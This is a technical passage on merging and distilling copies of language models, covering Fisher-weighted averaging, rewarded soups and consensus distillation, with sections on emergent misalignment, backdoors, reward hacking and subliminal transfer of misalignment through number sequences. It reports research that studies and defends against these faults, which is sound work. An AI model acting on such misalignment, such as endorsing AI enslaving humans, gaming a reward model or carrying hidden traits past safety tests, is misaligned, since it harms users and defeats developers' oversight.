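Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, give each weight its own mixing proportions, based on an estimate of curvature. For weight $j$ of copy $i$ they compute the Fisher information,

$$F_i^{(j)} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_i(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_i(y|x)}{\partial \theta^{(j)}}\right)^2\right].$$

To estimate it, they feed the copy inputs $x$ from its own training data, sample outputs $y$, and measure how quickly each output's log-probability changes with the weight. They square these slopes and average them. A high value means that a small change to the weight would alter the copy's outputs a lot. Each merged weight is then

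$$\theta^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i^{(j)}\,\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i \lambda_i F_i^{(j)}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the importance the developer gives to copy $i$. This has the same form as the best compromise above, with Fisher information in place of curvature. If the two copies in the one-weight example had Fisher values of 9 and 1, the merge would land on 0.1.

For a copy that has learned to predict data as well as it can, the Fisher information $F$ equals the curvature of the loss. The match is weaker for copies trained on rewards. Moving a copy's weights by a small amount $\delta$ changes its output distribution by about $\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$ in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Fisher-weighted merging therefore finds, approximately, the model whose outputs stay closest to those of the copies, with each copy compared on its own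 data. But the Fisher information doesn't measure how changes in outputs affect reward, and a change may greatly reduce $R_1$ while hardly affecting $R_2$. The method also ignores interactions between weights, because storing a value for every pair of weights would take far too much memory.

The evidence for Fisher-weighted merging comes from tests of skills rather than preferences. Matena and Raffel downloaded five fine-tuned copies of BERT for each of three language tasks. Fisher-weighted merging beat plain averaging on all three and performed about as well as an ensemble of the five copies. Estimating the Fisher weights takes roughly as much extra computation as training on the examples used for the estimate. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) avoids most of this computation by reusing a record of squared gradients already produced during training. On eight datasets, its merged models were considerably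 more accurate than standard Fisher merges, although the method could do worse when the copies had not finished training.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues also tested averaging on real networks. They trained one copy for each reward from a shared starting point, then averaged the copies in whatever proportions a user wanted. The alternative is to train a new model on the weighted reward for every new set of proportions. The table compares the results of the two approaches.

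| Task | Rewards | Averaging compared with training on the weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly worse |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Completeness, factual accuracy | Slightly better |
| Captioning images | Two measures of word overlap | Equal |
| Captioning images | METEOR, which also credits synonyms, and another measure | Worse |
| Generating images | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
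| Simulated walking | Speed alone, speed minus a penalty for effort | Slightly worse |

The summaries were at most 32 tokens long and came from LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion weights. To compare the methods across the full range of trade-offs, the researchers measured the area between each method's curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Averaging did slightly worse than the other method on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Averaging still worked when the researchers doubled the length of training on the two tasks where they tried it.

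In the image-generation test, a merged model with a 10% or 20% share of the second copy scored higher than the first copy on the reward the first copy was trained on. The researchers suggest that averaging also reduces random variation between training runs, which could explain why it sometimes beats training on the weighted reward.

These rewards were often similar. For the helpful assistant task, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, and they differed mainly in their design and training. Their average was therefore a compromise between several measures of the same quality. Only the walking task involved something like a difference in disposition, with one copy trained to be risky and the other cautious. On that task, training directly on the intermediate reward did slightly better than merging the copies.

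In one experiment, researchers trained three copies of a model to locate objects in photographs, one copy each for small, medium and large objects. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones, and the equal average of all three copies performed about as well as the shared starting point. Training on the three rewards together did little better. The experiment tested a skill rather than a preference, but it shows that averaging can give acceptable results on every reward simply by undoing the copies' separate training.

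Averaging the copies compared best with training on the weighted reward when the rewards were similar. Results got worse when the researchers added an image-generation reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. They expect averaging to do even worse with completely opposed rewards, because the copies would move further apart and the ratios between curvatures would grow.

### Personalized soups

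Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, trained copies towards preferences that do conflict, though they never merged two opposites. They chose three pairs of instructions:

- write for a primary-school child, or for someone with a PhD in the field;
- be concise, or leave out no background information;
- be friendly and funny, or be unfriendly.

Researchers trained six copies of Tulu, a chat model with 7 billion weights, each toward a different preference, using GPT-4 instead of human annotators. The preferences formed three pairs. A simulated user picked one preference from each pair, and the researchers averaged the weights of the three matching copies, so six training runs covered eight combinations.

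The strongest alternative tested was a single model trained on all eight combinations of preferences, with the desired ones written in the prompt. GPT-4 preferred the merged models to this one in 53.0% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, but the 24 human judges preferred them in only 43.8%. When the alternative was the untrained Tulu model with the preferences in its prompt, GPT-4 preferred the merged models 55.0% of the time and the human judges preferred them 62.5% of the time.

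Merging made it much easier to add preferences. When the researchers added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the number of combinations rose to 16, but they had to train only two new copies. The single model had to be retrained on every combination. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59.1% of the comparisons, but the researchers report no human ratings for this test.

The judges compared the answers on each of the three preferences separately, and the answer that won on more of them won overall. A merged model could therefore lose its friendly tone completely and still win by being simple and concise. The researchers never averaged the child-level copy with the PhD-level one, so nobody knows whether the merged model would suit a reader in between, switch between the two styles, or confuse readers.

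### Averaging reward models and policies

Developers can also average reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights into one to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score highly but aren't what people wanted. This can happen because training leads the model to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and because the human judgements used to train the reward model are inconsistent.

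Averaging should help with both problems if the reward models make different errors, because it shrinks whatever only one model has learned. But it would also shrink the consistent preference of a minority if only one of the models had learned it.

*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages policies, the reinforcement learning term for the models that produce the answers. Training with rewards normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which protects earlier knowledge but limits the reward. WARP addresses this trade-off by merging at three stages. First, during training, the penalty is for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent weights. Spherical interpolation then combines several separately trained policies. Finally, the developer moves the merged model part of the way back to the starting model.

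Google used improved versions of both averaging methods to train Gemma 3, a family of open models released in 2025. However, WARP's policies are all trained on the same reward, so its success is little evidence of what happens when copies with different preferences are merged.

### Merging helpful, honest and harmless copies

Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between merging copies and mixing their training data. They trained on ten datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better for its helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or some combination of these. They merged the five copies of each model in 13 ways and also trained single models on mixtures of all the data.

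Training a copy toward one goal can make it worse at another. Honesty training made one copy of Mistral more honest but lowered its score for avoiding needless refusals from 74.7 to 60.8. Harmlessness training raised another copy's score for safe behaviour from 78.1 to 85.4 but lowered its honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0.

The overall score is the average percentage improvement in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original model. Llama's gains in harmlessness came mainly from fewer needless refusals, so the middle column shows Llama's overall score recalculated without the test for such refusals.

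| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama, without the refusal test | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, fixed proportions | 3.85 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| Mixed data, conflicts filtered out | 10.16 | 2.54 | 1.53 |
| Plain averaging | 7.39 | 3.35 | 0.04 |
| Rewarded soup | 9.60 | 3.06 | −0.16 |
| TSVM | 13.00 | 1.34 | 2.45 |
| RESM | 14.97 | 2.95 | 3.36 |

TSVM splits each layer's task vector into directions, keeps the strongest, and makes those from different copies perpendicular to each other before adding them. RESM, the researchers' own method, also adjusts how much each copy contributes and how many directions to keep in each layer.

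Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, and that the methods designed to handle conflicts do best. In the published scores, plain averaging does worse than carefully filtered data on both Llama and Mistral, while the more elaborate methods, TSVM and RESM, do better. But if the refusal test is left out, plain averaging scores higher than filtered data, TSVM and RESM on Llama, though RESM and TSVM still lead on Mistral.

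The effect on honesty depended on the model. All 13 merging methods lowered Mistral's honesty score, by between 0.4 and 6.1 points, while the three data mixtures lowered it by about 0.2 points or less. On Llama, eight of the 13 merging methods scored higher on honesty than the best data mixture.

The study tests conflicts between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which are broad goals that a single answer can often satisfy at once. Its helpfulness score consists mostly of tests in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which measure skill. The study therefore does not show what happens when two copies prefer different answers to the same request and no answer fully satisfies both.

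### Averaging behaviour, averaging rewards and reaching an agreement

In the food parcel example, copy A shares ten parcels equally and copy B gives them all to the family that asked first. Suppose their trainers would score four possible decisions as follows.

| Decision | A's reward | B's reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parcels each | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All ten to the first family | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
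| Seven to the first family, three to the second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five each, and the first family has first claim on tomorrow's delivery | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The seven-three split is roughly halfway between the two behaviours and satisfies neither preference. It fails A's test because it is unequal, and B's because it gives food to the second family before meeting the first family's request. Under the bowl-shaped rewards assumed earlier, a halfway position would make each side lose only a quarter of what it stands to lose, but here both sides lose all of it.

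Averaging the copies' behaviour and averaging their rewards can lead to quite different decisions. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model has a known ideal result. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the trained model's probability is

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R_i(y)/\beta}.$$

Putting the weighted reward into this formula gives

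$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \sum_i \mu_i \log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Training a model on the average reward has the effect of multiplying the copies' probabilities, as a weighted geometric mean relative to the starting model. An ensemble adds the probabilities instead.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to make any of the four decisions and $\beta = 0.1$. Copy A then shares equally about 95% of the time, and Copy B gives everything to the first family about 95% of the time. Each copy chooses the fourth decision about 5% of the time, so an equal ensemble of the two does too. A model trained on the average reward chooses it 79% of the time.

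Averaging the copies' weights guarantees neither result. If the weights are close enough that the network is almost linear between them, averaging them approximates averaging the copies' outputs before they are converted to probabilities, which is closer to multiplying the probabilities. Otherwise, the merged model could make any of the four decisions, including the one nobody wants.

*PoEM* (2026) uses the averaged log-ratios in this formula to predict, from existing models, the outcome of training on a combined reward. The strength of the prediction needs correcting because some common training algorithms rescale every reward to the same spread, so a model trained on a combined reward receives full-size updates even if the rewards partly cancel. The average of the log-ratios is not rescaled this way, so for $N$ uncorrelated rewards of equal size and weight, it is too weak by a factor of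 $\sqrt{N}$. A developer combining four models would need to double it.

The formula predicts that habits learned from directly opposed rewards will fade. If $R_2 = -R_1$, the equally weighted reward is zero for every answer, so the ideal model is the shared starting point. An ensemble of the two copies would instead keep both habits and alternate between them.

Maximising an average reward also differs from choosing what the two sides would agree to, because the average depends on the scale each side's trainers used. Suppose B's trainers had scored decisions from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. Giving everything to the first family would then have a mean reward of 5, against 3.85 for the fourth decision, although nobody's preferences had changed. People negotiating over the parcels would have no reason to accept a different outcome just because one side used larger numbers. In practice,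 Jang and colleagues got better results from a single reward model than from several, and suspected this was because separate models' scores are hard to put on a common scale.

Agreement also depends on what each side can expect if talks fail, and on whether it would accept taking turns or tossing a coin. Theorems on combining preferences show when a weighted sum is the right way to represent a joint choice, but not how much weight each side's preferences should get.

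These merging experiments measured how highly the merged models scored on the original rewards, or how often a judge preferred their answers, but none tested for agreement. A direct test would give a merged model disputes that its parent models decide differently, then ask people who hold each preference whether they could accept its decision. It should include cases with a third option that both sides would accept but neither parent model would choose, because a compromise and a mixture of habits differ most clearly in those cases.

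## Does one badly trained copy corrupt the merged model?

One badly trained copy might corrupt the merged model. Suppose nine of ten copies have learned to hand out food parcels fairly, and the tenth has learned to favour whoever flatters it. Averaging shrinks a change that only one copy made to a tenth of its size, which might be enough to remove the fault. But a copy with unusually large weight changes can dominate a merge, and some safety habits collapse after small changes to the weights. A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up its habits, even when the data look harmless.

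### Emergent misalignment

A copy trained on bad examples of one narrow task can behave badly well beyond that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

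Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and an open Qwen coding model. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Faulty code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter.

Training on bad medical or financial advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. To find out where the misalignment spreads, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) wrote harmful answers for twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and request (advice, tutoring, criticism or a summary). They trained a separate copy on each combination and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new kind of request. Further training on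 good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought it close to zero.

### Merging a faulty copy's weights

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues merged specialist language models with several popular methods and tested the results for skill and safety. The merged models inherited their parents' misalignment along with their skills. To address this, the team generated questions about safety and about the specialists' fields, then used both sets to choose how much of each parent to include, treating safety as one more skill to optimise. These results are a reason to check for safety when merging, but they do not imply that a fault always survives.

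Other work supports the idea that merging can dilute a bad disposition. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that mixing a specialist's task vector with one from safety training made the specialist safer and kept it useful. *SafeMERGE* merges a specialist's layers with those of a safe model only where the specialist's layers have departed from safe behaviour.

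The most detailed measurements come from September 2026. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged misaligned copies made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. $r$ is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The trained addition is called an adapter.

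One copy had learned to give bad medical advice and another to give risky financial advice, and both had become broadly misaligned. Zhou and Rodolà mixed the medical copy with increasing amounts of either the financial copy or a benign copy trained for an unrelated task. They rescaled the benign copy's changes to the same length as the medical copy's. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of a baseline. For the two misaligned copies, the baseline is the weighted average of their separate rates. For mixtures with a benign copy, it is the medical copy's own rate.

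| Share of the other copy | Qwen 14B, other copy misaligned | Qwen 14B, other copy benign | Llama 8B, other copy misaligned | Llama 8B, other copy benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging a misaligned copy in equal parts with a benign one halved the misaligned copy's weight change but removed 99% of its broad misalignment. When both copies were misaligned, almost all of the misalignment survived, even though they had learned it from different subjects.

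Broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow fault that came with it. In a Qwen mixture that was 40% benign copy, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. Across four misaligned copies and seven mixing proportions, the narrow fault survived significantly better in 22 of 28 cases and significantly worse in none. A developer who tests a merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice.

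The narrow fault may last longer than broad misalignment because the weight changes encode it more redundantly. When Zhou and Rodolà kept a random 60% of an unmerged copy's weight changes, about 30% of the narrow fault survived in Qwen and 20% in Llama. Broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%.

Methods designed to reduce interference weakened both kinds of fault more than plain mixing did. When the benign copy made up 10% of the mix in Qwen, plain mixing kept 85% of each fault, while TIES, one of these methods, kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow fault. This doesn't justify using TIES as a safety measure, because it could weaken a good disposition in the same way.

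A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Averaging with clean copies can also weaken it, because those copies have not learned to respond to the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Merging harmless copies might produce a new fault. Zhou and Rodolà tested a related possibility with a skill, extracting a secret word from another model's internal states. A model trained jointly on two tasks succeeded 23.7% of the time, although neither task had taught it to do this. Copies trained on one task each reached at most 9.5%, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%. Merging did not recreate a behaviour that emerged only from joint training, but a harmful disposition might behave differently.

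### Keeping only what the teachers agree on

Developers can also look for faults by comparing the copies' predictions. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that datasets collected independently for the same purpose will teach the same useful behaviour but have different faults. They train one teacher model on each dataset, generate new answers using only what the teachers agree on, and train a new student model on those answers. Developers don't need to know in advance which teacher is bad or what its fault is.

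Averaging the teachers' predictions would not be enough. If one teacher makes a harmful token ten times as likely as the shared starting point does and another leaves it unchanged, their mean still makes it 5.5 times as likely. Multiplying their probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling makes it at least 3.1 times as likely.

A consensus rule gives the unchanged teacher something closer to a veto. At each step, every teacher receives the same prompt and the same answer so far, and gives a probability $\pi_i(v)$ to each possible next token $v$. The minimum rule takes the lowest of these probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

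$$\pi_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}$$

The base-relative rule compares each teacher with the shared starting point. If every teacher raised a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if every teacher lowered it, the smallest decrease. Otherwise, it keeps the starting probability. It then rescales the results in the same way.

Suppose two teachers have learned to tell jokes, and teacher 2 has also learned to give harmful advice. The next token can begin a joke, harmful advice or sound advice.

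| | Joke | Harmful advice | Sound advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Minimum rule | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Averaging triples the probability of harmful advice. The minimum rule limits the raw score for harmful advice to 0.10, but rescaling raises it to 0.17. The base-relative rule stays closest to the starting point because it also restores some of the probability of sound advice.

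After choosing a token, the system adds it to the answer and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

In their simplest test, Narang and colleagues taught two copies of a Qwen model to end every answer with a joke. One copy also learned to begin each answer with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". A student trained on answers from the minimum rule kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers and never used either opening. Adapter merging and training on the pooled data also kept the jokes but kept more of the unwanted openings.

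A more realistic test used four teachers. All of them learned the skill of recognising what people want from a voice assistant. One, two or three also learned to give bad medical advice, and the rest learned to give good medical advice. Before being combined, the bad teachers gave bad advice in 39 to 46 of 80 answers, the good teachers in 2 to 5, and the starting model in 1. The table shows the number of bad answers out of 80 after combining the teachers.

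| Bad teachers | Adapter merging | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule | Three-teacher quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 19 | 13 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 of 4 | 29 | 13 | 3 | 36 |

All these methods recognised requests about equally well, with 86% to 88% correct, compared with 66% for the starting model. With one bad teacher, adapter merging already reduced the fault to about the level of the good teachers, while a single model trained on pooled data still gave 17 bad answers. The base-relative rule helped much more when two or three teachers were bad, because one good teacher could prevent the others from raising the probability of a harmful token. The bad teachers had all trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so the experiment did not test independent sources. It also used only 16 medical questions, each asked five times, so small differences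 between methods mean little.

The quorum in the last column requires support from three teachers instead of all four. It works well until three teachers share the fault. If at most $k$ teachers share any one fault and $m$ teachers have learned the useful behaviour, the quorum $q$ should satisfy $k < q \le m$, but a developer who does not know which teachers are bad can only estimate $k$.

Requiring full agreement also discards useful lessons if one copy never learned them. When three of four teachers had learned to end with a joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while requiring only three teachers to agree produced 104. Different wording can also block agreement. When one teacher introduced the joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept the joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues raised this to 111 by having the teachers write short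 continuations and counting similar ones as partial agreement.

Consensus has other drawbacks. Before distillation, the base-relative rule requires running four teachers and the starting model for every token. Training a student limits this extra computation to one round of generating data. In the voice-assistant test, the students performed much like their slower teacher systems, with 2 to 4 bad medical answers out of 80. But on a stricter test that required every detail of the request to be right, the base-relative rule scored 59.7% with one bad teacher, compared with 62.5% for adapter merging.

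Distillation was less reliable in another test, where all six teachers told jokes and five had also been trained on bad medical advice. Adapter merging kept the joke in 268 of 320 answers and gave bad advice in 43. The base-relative rule kept the joke in 251 and gave bad advice in 5, but the student distilled from it kept the joke in only 203 and gave bad advice in 12.

These rules treat a fault and a worthwhile minority view the same way. In the food parcel example, copy A makes an equal split more likely and copy B makes it less likely. The base-relative rule would treat this as disagreement and return to the starting model's behaviour, so both habits would fade.

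### Distilling from a misaligned teacher

Distillation can pass on misalignment even if the student never reads anything the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues showed this in May 2026. They made misaligned teachers from Llama, Qwen and OLMo models and used them to train students that began as the original, well-behaved versions. They compared three kinds of training:

- The student imitates answers written by the teacher.
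- The student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible token in those answers.
- The student writes its own answers, and the teacher only scores the tokens the student chose. This is on-policy distillation.

When the teacher wrote the answers, another AI model removed any misaligned answers before training. The table shows how often Llama students gave misaligned answers to requests for advice or criticism about medicine and sport. The teachers did so 83.3% of the time and the starting model 6.7%.

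| Kind of training | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching all probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher scores the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation was only reinforcing a few bad answers that the student already gave. They removed misaligned answers before the student could learn from them, which left about 80% to 85% of the answers. The student still became just as misaligned, so the teacher's scores must have been shifting it through answers that looked acceptable.

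The teacher also had more influence than the text on what kind of misalignment the student acquired. When a Qwen model trained to be a bad medical tutor was the teacher, the student was misaligned 52.8% of the time using the teacher's own answers and 51.7% of the time using answers from a model trained to write bad sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the students' rates were 12.8% and 16.4%. The prompts mainly affected how much misalignment passed to the student, as the lower figures for mathematics problems show.

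With all three kinds of training, aligned teachers also brought misaligned students close to the original model's behaviour. But each student learned from one teacher at a time, so these experiments don't show whether nine aligned teachers would correct the influence of one misaligned teacher.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait to a student model through data that have nothing to do with the trait. In a typical experiment, a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and researchers remove any output that contains words. A student trained on the numbers becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

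In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment can pass from one model to another through number sequences. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned teacher, then had it write the sequences. They removed those containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training on the rest could still make a student model misaligned.

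The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, $\tau$ the teacher's task vector, and $J$ the matrix of slopes that describes how small weight changes affect the network's outputs on some unrelated data. If the teacher's changes are small, its outputs differ from the student's by about $J\tau$. The student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, which changes its weights by

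$$\delta = \eta J^\top J\tau.$$

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\tau^\top\delta = \eta\,\tau^\top J^\top J\tau = \eta\|J\tau\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher unless their outputs on the data are identical, even if the data is just numbers or random noise. Since $\tau$ contains everything the teacher learned, moving in its direction can give the student traits unrelated to the data. The argument requires both models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the difference between their outputs also reflects where they started. Copies of one model meet this requirement exactly, at least at the beginning of training.

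The argument does not guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. The student might move only a little in the teacher's direction, or move mainly along parts of $\tau$ that do not affect the trait.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning in language models comes from low-rank training. They trained Qwen students on numbers generated by teachers that favored a particular animal, and varied the rank of the adapters. The effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. When the teacher favored wolves, students named wolves 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The best rank varied from animal to animal, and dolphins showed no effect at any rank.

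The effect also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The rank-32 students had trained with Qwen's standard prompt, and when Nief and colleagues removed it for the test, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little. Subliminal learning in these models therefore looks like a fragile association with a familiar context, which would make it less worrying for a developer who trains all the weights.

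But a test for one animal could miss transfer to related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on data from each teacher changed the probability of 30 answers. A teacher that preferred the colour emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 such comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. Transfer was consistently stronger between similar traits than between unrelated ones, including in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning. However, Zhao and Zhong trained every student with rank-8 adapters, so their results do not show that the effect occurs with full training.

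A much smaller network provides better evidence against a purely low-rank explanation. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained all the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave the teacher ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no task. They then trained a student with the same random starting weights to match the teacher's three extra outputs, using only noise as input. The student recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had not trained its digit outputs.

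Chauhan and Shah argue that a shared start lets the student align its internal representations with the teacher's. When they froze the student's first layer, which stopped it from adjusting how it represented inputs, its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 15.2% in that set of runs. Freezing the last layer lowered accuracy only to 38.2%. Transfer also failed when training moved the teacher too far from the shared start. A teacher trained with a high learning rate still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student did no better than chance.

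These results show that subliminal transfer doesn't require LoRA, but digit recognition is a skill rather than a disposition, and the network is tiny compared with a language model. The disagreement is partly about scale and partly about what to measure. The misalignment results from Askin and colleagues don't settle it, because they also used LoRA for their 7- to 14-billion-weight models. Researchers could settle it by training all the weights of a large language model on a misaligned teacher's number sequences, then testing for a wide range of harmful behaviour in several contexts.

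One possible defence is to average the outputs of teachers with different random starts. In the digit experiment, averaging five such teachers reduced the student's accuracy from 64.3% to 19.8%, because their signals conflicted. That defence is not available when all the teachers are copies of one model, but relying on what the teachers have in common may work better. Narang and colleagues combined two teachers that shared a joke-telling habit but had hidden preferences for pandas and eagles. Their base-relative student kept the joke in 86.2% of answers, and its preference for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

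### What decides whether a fault survives

When a developer merges weights, the merged model keeps more of a fault when more copies share it. In the four-teacher experiment, the merged model kept about 13% of the bad teachers' average rate of bad advice when one teacher was bad, 45% when two were, and 67% when three were. But counting only the copies with the same narrow fault can underestimate the risk. The copies trained on medical and financial advice had different narrow faults but the same broad misalignment. Averaging ten such copies could dilute each narrow fault while preserving the broad misalignment.

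The size of each copy's weight changes matters as well as the number of good and bad copies. Zhou and Rodolà also merged misaligned Llama copies with a benign copy trained for retrieval, this time without rescaling its changes. A 10% share of that copy was enough to remove both the broad misalignment and the narrow fault. A small share of a bad copy could likewise override good copies if its changes were much larger than theirs, just as refusal dominated harm grading when refusal's task vector was four to five times as long.

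The route can matter more than either of these. With the same four teachers, three of them bad, adapter merging gave 29 bad answers out of 80 and the base-relative rule gave 3. Multi-teacher distillation, which assigns a teacher to each task, may not dilute the fault where it is most likely to appear. If the bad copy is the only medical teacher, it scores every medical answer the student writes, however many good teachers cover other subjects.

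## How do developers combine copies by having one model learn from the others?

In 2026, many developers trained specialists separately from one checkpoint and then combined them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi described the method in January in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), with teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) called it the main technique for merging the model's specialists, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explained how the chip maker NVIDIA had redesigned its post-training around it. Reports followed on several coding models and agentic models, which use tools to carry out long tasks. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five teachers, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) four. NVIDIA used the method again for one of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super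 and Lightning* (2026), where the student was the same checkpoint that the teachers had branched from.

KAT-Coder's developers, at the video company Kuaishou, chose distillation because averaging weights or adding task vectors often produced a "see-saw effect", in which one skill improved and another got worse. DeepSeek gives a similar reason and says distillation also avoids the losses it associates with reinforcement learning on all subjects at once. Some developers use both methods. IQuest's team, for example, merges weights at several stages, before and after distillation.

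### One training step

Suppose copy A, which shares food parcels equally, is one of the teachers. A training step works as follows.

1. The student receives a task and writes its own answer.
2. The subject of the task determines the teacher. Here, requests about food parcels go to copy A.
3. The teacher reads the task and the student's answer. At each position, it gives a probability for the next token, but it writes nothing itself.
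4. The training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The usual measure of the difference is the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q(v)$, then

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise. "Reverse" means the average uses the student's probabilities, not the teacher's.

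Suppose only two tokens are possible: "five", which begins an equal split, and "ten", which gives everything to the first family. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives "five" 0.9 and "ten" 0.1. The divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.$$

If training raises the student's probability of "five" to 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.15. At 0.9 it is zero.

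DeepSeek's developers calculate this sum over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Motif's and IQuest's developers save computation by scoring only the token the student chose, using $\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$. In the example, "five" scores +0.59 and "ten" scores −1.61. The average score over the student's own choices is −0.51, the negative of the divergence. This method is therefore right on average, but its scores vary a lot from token to token, and DeepSeek's developers found that this variation often made training unstable.

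NVIDIA addressed this in the second stage of distilling Nemotron 3.5 Super by setting a floor of about −0.22 on each token's score. The floor steadies training, but it also limits how strongly a teacher can discourage the student from doing something the teacher would almost never do.

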